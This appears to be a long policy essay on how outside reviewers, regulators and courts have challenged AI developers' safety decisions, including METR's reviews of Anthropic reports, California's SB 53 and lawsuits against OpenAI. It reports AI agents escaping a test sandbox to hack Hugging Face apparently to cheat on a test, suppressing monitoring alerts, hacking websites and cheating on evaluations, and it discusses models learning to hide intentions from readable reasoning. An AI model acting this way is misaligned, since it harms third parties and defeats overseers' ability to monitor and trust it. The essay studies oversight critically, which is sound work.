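The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's argument had important gaps for a decision with so much at stake, but their findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. They praised DeepMind for making its reasoning unusually explicit and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

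DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply or a revised safety case, and the reviewers do not record what the company said about their draft. Their paper is dated 23 April 2026, eleven months after the safety case, which DeepMind had expected to hold only into the near future. The reviewers point out that an AI developer will meanwhile be improving abilities such as planning and understanding people, which make a product more useful but would also help it scheme. The review scores 0 on the scale of effects because, although it produced a good critique, DeepMind disclosed nothing new and there is no evidence that anything changed as a result.

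### What METR learned by asking

METR could question Anthropic directly. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions by the models themselves that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR also saw a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) indicates how much the argument changed over the next ten weeks. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real doubt about a claim but does not affect the overall conclusion. These counts are only a rough guide to how much Anthropic corrected, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others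 in conversation. Anthropic (2025) confirms in its report that it made edits in response to the reviews, so this challenge reaches level 2.

The most revealing correction concerned the models' written reasoning. The models reason in words before they answer, and people can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for expressing such intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the models in this way. Anthropic first indicated that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Its first answer had come from an internal miscommunication.

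No reader of the public report could have caught this mistake, because the answer was confidential. But METR had limited means of checking what it was told, and Anthropic was not answering under oath, unlike the advisers in the American cooling hearing. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic appealed for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train successive models.

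The same issue came up with later models after the report was corrected. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report again had a section on grading that affected the models' reasoning, and thezvi's long commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, described the amount of such grading as "quite a lot".

Anthropic assumed that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's record to count in its favour. Other outsiders could only point to this assumption, but METR could test it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately described how its training had changed between the two models. METR judged the changes large enough that the older model's record offered no strong assurance about the newer one. METR's own tests supported this judgment, finding 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, although it had not used identical methods to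 find them.

Anthropic revised that report too. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and published its reviews of both versions with a list of the differences. This is another level 2 effect, and the list makes it unusually easy to trace.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low". The worry is that a model able to do research by itself could speed up AI development or work on weapons faster than anyone could prepare for the results. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure progress towards that ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

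METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer.
- The title and introduction told employees that their answers would help to rule a higher level of risk in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
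- Five people first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with those whose answers implied less.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anyone could have learned about the five original answers from the Opus 4.6 system card, but the missing answer became known only through Anthropic's correspondence with METR.

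METR also objected, without relying on special access, that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could take over research completely. Progress could still speed up enormously if models carried out and analysed every experiment and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during months of public use.

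METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. As with the sabotage report, METR published one review of the original text and another that took account of the expected changes. If Anthropic made the correction, it belongs near the bottom of level 2, because the company would still be drawing the same conclusion from the same survey of 16 people.

### Vouching for what the public cannot read

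METR reads the passages that Anthropic redacts from its public reports and tells the public whether they matter. It considers what kind of information is missing, whether Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it is sound, whether the benefit of secrecy outweighs the loss of transparency, and whether the redacted text affects any of METR's disagreements with the company.

The redaction process worked fairly well in October 2025. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked all of them, and METR thought they were justified on balance. Of the redacted subjects, only the growth in computing power between models and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment. At METR's request, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had withheld on both. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions, and METR thought Anthropic could have released some of the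 information in one of them with little downside.

Readers therefore had an outside reviewer's assurance that the marked gaps in the report hid nothing decisive. The assurance covered only those gaps. Anthropic also gave METR private information that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether it should have been public. Some of this information led METR to drop or downgrade an objection, so readers could see the change but not always the reason for it.

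By November 2026 METR had much deeper access but could publish much less of what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable reason, since helping rivals move faster could itself increase the risk. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

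METR revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

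Most readers would have taken the public wording to mean a figure further from two, though the wording was not false. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress as one of its conditions. The disclosure counts as level 1.

Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried a summary that omitted the limit to well-specified tasks and reported that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year.

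### Reviews that arrive after the release

METR's reviews have taken between one month and several, and Anthropic's power over what METR may publish has changed along the way:

| METR's review | Timing | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 (69 days) | Checked the text for confidential information |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 (29 days) | Could redact or veto |
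| Automated research, February report | Began on 6 March 2026, published in May | Could redact or veto |
| Misalignment, August report | Models as of 15 July 2026, published on 20 October (97 days later) | Could redact or veto |
| Automated research, August report | Models as of 15 July 2026, published on 5 November (113 days later) | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident when METR published its sabotage review. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that record. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it is only available after release, so a review that depends on it cannot help decide whether to release the model.

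The next review was more seriously out of date. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by the time METR finished, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi estimates that the improvement between the two was equal to several ordinary release cycles. METR's agreement that the older model was safe gave no information about the newer one. In the autumn, METR was still reviewing the August report as Anthropic neared the earliest date for the next report under the three-to-six-month schedule.

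Reviewers could probably work faster. The four person-months spent on DeepMind's safety case would take six people about three weeks if they worked full time and had all the documents at the start. Barrett and colleagues found that many of their eventual criticisms were already in their first-reading notes, at least in outline. More experienced members spotted more of them. A quick reading by experts before a release might therefore catch a good share of the problems, though it would not have revealed the miscommunication at Anthropic, which took repeated questions to uncover.

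None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release. METR reserves the label "critical" for faults serious enough to make it reject a report's conclusion, and it did not use the label in its reviews up to May 2026. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic's executives would do if METR found a risk unacceptable shortly before a launch. The training delay that Amodei announced came 25 days after METR's November findings, but there is no more reason to credit METR for it than to credit the campaigners who had criticised the company.

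### Who controls the reviewer

The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and, under a change Anthropic made in April 2026, can also request a review itself. The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR conducted its reviews of that report under arrangements with Anthropic.

The framework otherwise requires an outside review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public report is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge that conclusion. Anthropic has considerable control over whether these conditions are met. If the company decides that a model has not reached the threshold, this rule does not require it to let anyone check that decision. The November disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the early warning threshold was about this kind of question.

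When a review is compulsory, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, so both may have finished considering it before the outside comments arrive. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

Money's effect on the relationship is harder to judge. METR is a nonprofit that accepts donations, and the detailed accounts of its reviews up to May 2026 mention no fee from Anthropic. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI developers. But even if METR takes no fee, it needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, and might reasonably worry about losing that access after a very hostile review. There is no sign that this has softened its findings, and its criticism of the employee survey was fairly blunt.

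Anthropic's power to veto publication was a more obvious weakness. Readers cannot tell from the published reviews whether Anthropic ever used it, because a blocked review would not be among them. In spring 2026 the company let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, with company computers and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. *Review of the "Misalignment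 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published five days later, was still done under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR has also tried a broader approach, making its own assessment instead of criticising a developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts on the subject, the companies decided which of their confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. This reduces a developer's power to set the terms of the argument, though METR still has to rely on the companies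 for much of its evidence.

### Whether expert review is a public challenge

Barrett and colleagues came closer to a public challenge in one respect, because any group with the right skills could have done what they did. DeepMind had published its argument, and the reviewers could choose what to criticize, but they had no way to make the company respond. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report alone, but members of the public had no formal way to add their own.

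METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions but showed that some of the reasoning behind them was weak. The safeguards committee in the American cooling hearing took a similar position when it accepted the reactors but admitted that nobody had measured the safety margin. Unlike in METR's review, citizens' groups wrote the questions in that 1972 hearing.

Reviewers also have a narrower task than the public might want. Under Anthropic's framework, they assess whether the information is adequate and the reasoning is sound, say where they disagree, and suggest how the company could reduce the risk. Their task does not include judging whether a model's benefits justify even a low risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

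People outside the process can still raise objections. Thezvi reviewed the 186-page August report and disputed Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. He pointed out that in one evaluation, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of old records, prompted by events at OpenAI. As in the CrowdStrike example, he used a specific failure to challenge a general assurance, but Anthropic's framework did not require the company to respond.

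## Complaints and lawsuits over AI safety claims in California

Outside reviewers such as METR depend on a developer's cooperation, but a government can demand answers without the developer's consent. California has tried to do this, first with a law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks and then with a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. A year earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large companies had opposed that bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under SB 53, which is less demanding, developers write their own safety rules and the state can penalise them for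 breaking them.

The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, defined as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

| Duty | What it involves | What an ordinary citizen can do |
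|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Read it and compare it with what the company does |
| Follow the framework | Carry out the tests and safeguards it promises | Send evidence of a breach to the state's attorney general |
| Make no misleading statements | Be truthful about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework | The same |
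| Report critical safety incidents | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report an incident to the same office, but not read the companies' reports |
| Protect whistleblowers | Not punish employees who report serious dangers | Nothing directly, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue |

SB 53, as Newsom signed it, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A citizen who spots a breach can't sue the developer under the Act or make the attorney general investigate. The Act also exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish annual summaries without naming the companies.

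### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. The rating means the model may be good enough at coding to enable significant cyber harm.

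The framework required models with a high cyber rating to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place for the release, and had therefore broken the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the allegation and the company's reply.

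OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

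Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company could not firmly establish. It said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but a model can lead a benchmark and still be unable to work alone for long.

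The timing of the clarification is harder to defend. A safety rule is useful to outsiders only if they can tell before a release what it will require, and OpenAI published its narrower reading together with the first model that benefited from it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires the developer to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company can avoid that step by describing the change as a clarification. The Act excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might help OpenAI if the wording really was unclear, but it makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

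The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. OpenAI had issued its clarification before the complaint, and there is no sign that it added a safeguard afterwards, so the challenge scores 0 on the scale of effects. The Midas Project's allegation was about as specific as an outsider could make it, but the group still had to wait for an official who was not required to tell it anything.

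### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its most advanced models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its public models from attempting dangerous cyber activity, and was relying on an isolated test environment to contain the two models. Agents running on the models (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) found a software vulnerability and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

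About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

SB 53 did not require that announcement. Under the Act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another provision covers some models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in was a serious warning, but the damage was far from catastrophic.

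On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent Altman a letter from the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The request was risky because developers use such evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing it.

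That month, OpenAI introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These changes would reach level 3 if a challenger had caused them. The letter scores 0 because OpenAI presented its new safeguards as a response to the break-in, and there is no evidence that the letter made a difference.

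On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack on OpenAI's own computers, although the company separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. The Next Web reported that the legislative session was almost over and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

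Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra protections might be necessary but could form a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them. OpenAI had made the same point about small companies a year earlier, when it argued against state rules.

### California's suit against OpenAI

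Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its parent foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta based the suit on two older laws rather than on SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which allows the state to act against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

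The first of these laws lets Bonta challenge OpenAI's safety claims directly. He says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead removed protections during testing, broke its internal policies and spent weeks ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim concerns the testing itself. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

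Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes at least 80 incidents as undisclosed, but on Xinhua's figures the number is somewhat over 50. These counts don't show how serious the incidents were. The ones Bonta describes include attacks on a foreign government's health database and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

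OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, which supports his point about other companies. This helps answer the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people. If every lab knew that containment was unreliable, OpenAI had less excuse for assuring the public that its tests were under strict control.

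Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court used another method, such as counting each customer who saw a misleading statement. An order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more than the penalties.

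The suit reaches level 1 because the state's investigation uncovered the number of incidents and the complaint made it public. According to Mills, OpenAI announced the same day Bonta sued that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. That could be a level 2 change, but such arrangements usually take more than a day, and neither OpenAI nor an independent evaluator has attributed the change to the suit or the investigation. Defendants in California's courts normally have 30 days to respond once served, so the case had barely begun in early December.

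Nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Bonta had also used the company's restructuring plan as leverage. In October 2025, after investigating the plan for a year and a half, he announced that he had obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) attributes the concessions to extensive negotiations. A promise to prioritise safety doesn't identify any technical decision that OpenAI had to change, so by itself it scores 0.

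### Suits by nonprofits

Private groups can't enforce SB 53, but they can try other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same break-in. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST wants the court to prevent further attacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

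To counter the obvious defence that the agents did the hacking, not the company, LASST cites a California law, in force since January. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST still has to address the requirement that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which suggests that nobody at the company knew at the time. This also supports Bonta's claim that OpenAI was not watching its agents properly. LASST may also have to explain why it is entitled to sue over an attack on somebody else's computers.

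On 12 November, a second group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

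To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits, unlike Bonta, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, as private parties have had to since 2004. In 2023 the state's supreme court made this easier for organisations by allowing a doctors' association to count staff time spent countering an insurer's policy. The cost of preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count, so the nonprofits need to point to other work that frontier AI development has forced on them.

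They must also persuade a judge to act before the disaster they fear has happened. Judge Pratt refused to shut 20 reactors in 1973 partly because he found the predicted harm speculative. An executive's warning is good evidence that the company takes a danger seriously, but it does not show which of its practices is unlawful. California's courts can also refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy that they think belongs to the legislature, as an order halting the work of five of the world's largest AI developers would. A narrower request, such as stopping a particular kind of test until the companies have fixed a known fault, would have a better chance.

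Both suits score 0 for now. Nobody has credited either of them with a disclosure or a changed decision.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more formal channels for complaints, but the public can use only some of them. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The European Commission's AI Office is the main enforcer for the general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Under Article 89, only businesses that build their own AI systems on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.

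Article 90 also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it does not have to act. Someone in Europe with a sound technical objection could try to interest one of these scientists in it. California has no equivalent panel, and the Midas Project had to take its objection to prosecutors and the press.

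### Slow courts and careful promises

A court's main advantage over a voluntary review is that it can punish a company for refusing to cooperate. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The intervenors in the reactor cooling hearing obtained far more from the AEC without subpoena power, because the agency released its internal papers. Now that Bonta has sued, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest of what he subpoenaed. The public may still not see it, since judges often keep trade secrets confidential and a settlement could end the case before much is disclosed.

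Lawsuits are also slow. Four months passed between the break-in and California's suit, and a trial could easily be years away. Bonta alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. By the time a court rules on the July 2026 test environment, OpenAI will probably have replaced both the environment and the models.

If Bonta wins, a judge may have to decide what counts as adequate containment. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. More human monitors, which a judge might reasonably want, might achieve little, because the 15 attorneys general cited reports that OpenAI's tests run so fast, and produce so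 much data, that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The Swedish environmental court had technical members to help with such questions, whereas a judge in San Francisco would have to rely largely on experts hired by the two sides.

Another risk is that developers will respond by promising less. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, and the deception claim against OpenAI depends on what the company told the public. A lawyer could sensibly advise a developer to replace a precise commitment, such as continuous human monitoring of every test, with "appropriate oversight". A company's candid disclosures can also be used against it. Boone reports that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

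So far there is little sign that litigation has led developers to say less about safety, and the state has ways to limit that effect. SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover, so a developer can be vague about a subject but cannot leave it out. The nuisance claim depends on how OpenAI ran its tests, so saying less would not have protected the company from it. A legal duty to monitor models in training, like the one OpenAI asked for in August, would bind a developer whatever its own framework promised.

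## What separated the challenges that changed decisions from those that did not

California's lawsuits are too recent to show whether a court can change how a developer tests its models, but most of the other challenges have gone far enough to compare. The table gives the highest level of effect that each clearly reached, from 0 (no traceable effect) to 3 (the decision-maker altered, delayed or stopped a design, release or project). Where an AI exercise has two scores, the first is for model behaviour and the second is for safety decisions.

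| Challenge | Access to evidence | Resources | Timing | Duty to answer | Who decided | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor intervenors, 1972–73 | Over 50,000 pages, cross-examination | Own time and money | Reactors already running | Sworn answers | Atomic Energy Commission | 1 (whole hearing: 2) |
| Cumbrian farmers, 1986 | Own knowledge of sheep and fells | Own time | Before the bentonite trial | None | Government scientists | 0 |
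| Danish panel on gene technology, 1987 | Expert witnesses | Public body | During parliament's debate | None known | Parliament | 3, provisionally |
| AIDS activists, 1987–92 | Seats on research committees | Own time, often full-time | Before and during trials | None at first, then committee votes | FDA and researchers | 3 |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | Briefings without the farm-trial results | Government | After camps had formed | Government promised a reply | Ministers | 0 |
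| Ryedale residents, 2007–08 | A flood model they helped to design | Research grant | Between two flood plans | None | Flood authorities | 3 |
| Swedish waste campaigners, 2011–22 | SKB's application, independent experiments | Public funds | Before approval | SKB had the burden of proof in court | Government | 2 |
| NASA forums, 2014 | Briefings NASA helped to write | NASA | Weeks before the choice | None | NASA | 0 |
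| Public constitution for Claude, 2023 | None about safety | Anthropic | Before training | None | Anthropic | 2 / 0 |
| Public testing of AI models, 2023–24 | The models themselves | Various organisers | Not tied to a release | None | Developers | 1 / 0 |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Invented chatbot requests | OpenAI | Rules already in use | None | OpenAI | 2 / 0 |
| METR's reviews, 2025–26 | Confidential drafts, staff | Nonprofit's staff | After release, with the report open to revision | By agreement | Anthropic | 2 |
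| Review of DeepMind's safety case, 2026 | Mostly published documents | Four person-months | Up to 11 months after publication | None | Google DeepMind | 0 |
| Readers of Anthropic's framework, 2026 | Published text | Own time | Between versions | None | Anthropic | 2 |
| Midas Project's complaint, 2026 | Published documents | Campaign group | After release | None | OpenAI, attorney general | 0 |
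| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | List of the county's AI tools | $500 per member | Tools already in use | None | County council | 0 so far |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 2026 | Subpoenas, partly answered | State | After the break-in | In court | Judge, pending | 1 |
| Nonprofits' suits, 2026 | Mostly public statements | Own funds | After the break-in, or before the feared harm | In court | Judges, pending | 0 so far |
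| Campaign statement on Anthropic, 2026 | No special access | Campaign group | Day before the stock market debut | None | Anthropic | 0 |

None of the three challenges at level 3 was about AI. The four AI challenges at level 2 changed a training principle, the wording of a rule or the text of a risk report, but none is known to have changed a safeguard or a release.

### Timing and a link to the decider

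Most successful challengers acted while the decision was still open. The Danish panel reported during a parliamentary debate, and the Ryedale residents started work when the authorities' plan had stalled and they had no replacement. But acting early did not guarantee success, since the Cumbrian farmers also gave their warning in time and NASA's forums reported before the agency chose. METR got Anthropic to change its report after the models were already in use, but the report was still open to revision. No challenger in the table persuaded a developer to withdraw a model.

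A formal link to the decision-maker has a similarly mixed record. The Danish panel and the people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted had such a link, and the EUROPTA comparison found that panels without one got little response. But GM Nation? and the NASA forums also had one, and both score 0. The Ryedale residents, who wanted researchers with no formal connection to the Environment Agency, reached level 3.

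### Evidence, money and answers

Access to internal evidence may explain why the two expert reviews of AI safety arguments had different results. Only METR had such access, and its review was the only one known to have led to revisions. But Anthropic had also agreed to respond, which could explain some of the difference. Access mattered less in other cases. The reactor intervenors saw many internal papers, but only level 1 is well established for their challenge. The readers who corrected Anthropic's threshold needed only the published text.

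Funding is a weaker explanation. Sweden paid its critics and they reached level 2, but the AIDS activists reached level 3 largely on their own time, and the government-funded GM Nation? debate did not influence the crop decisions. Time spent on the problem seems to have mattered more: the AIDS activists and the Ryedale residents had it, while NASA's participants did not. Money helped the Swedish groups mainly because it paid for staff to keep working on the subject.

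Requiring people to answer challenges has produced information more reliably than it has changed decisions. The reactor intervenors obtained sworn admissions, and the government replied to the GM Nation? debate, but there is no evidence that either response changed the decision. If the Cumbrian scientists had been required to answer the farmers, they would have had to explain why they thought the fences were harmless, but they could still have gone ahead with them.

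### Judges and outside leverage

An independent judge made a clear difference in Sweden, where SKB had to extend its argument about the canister. Judges have been less useful to challengers who wanted to stop something outright. American courts refused to shut the reactors, and Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court left the repository's approval in place. None of the three changes at level 3 came from a judge.

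In two of those three cases, the AIDS trials and the Pickering flood scheme, the challengers had leverage outside the procedure. The Danish panel had no comparable leverage over parliament, though many members already favoured caution. Public pressure has so far achieved less for AI's critics. The campaign statement has had no traceable effect, even though it appeared when Anthropic had strong reason to care about its reputation. Most of the smaller revisions at level 2 needed no leverage, so leverage may matter mainly when a change is expensive.

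### Cheap proposals and allies inside

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), a study of Spanish local government, suggests another explanation. It analysed what happened to 571 proposals from public participation in three regions. A paper on the project's methods, by Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, describes a slightly larger set of 611 proposals, from 39 exercises in 25 municipalities. The researchers established whether the local authority had rejected each proposal, carried out a partial or modified version, or implemented it in full, and they did not count promises to act.

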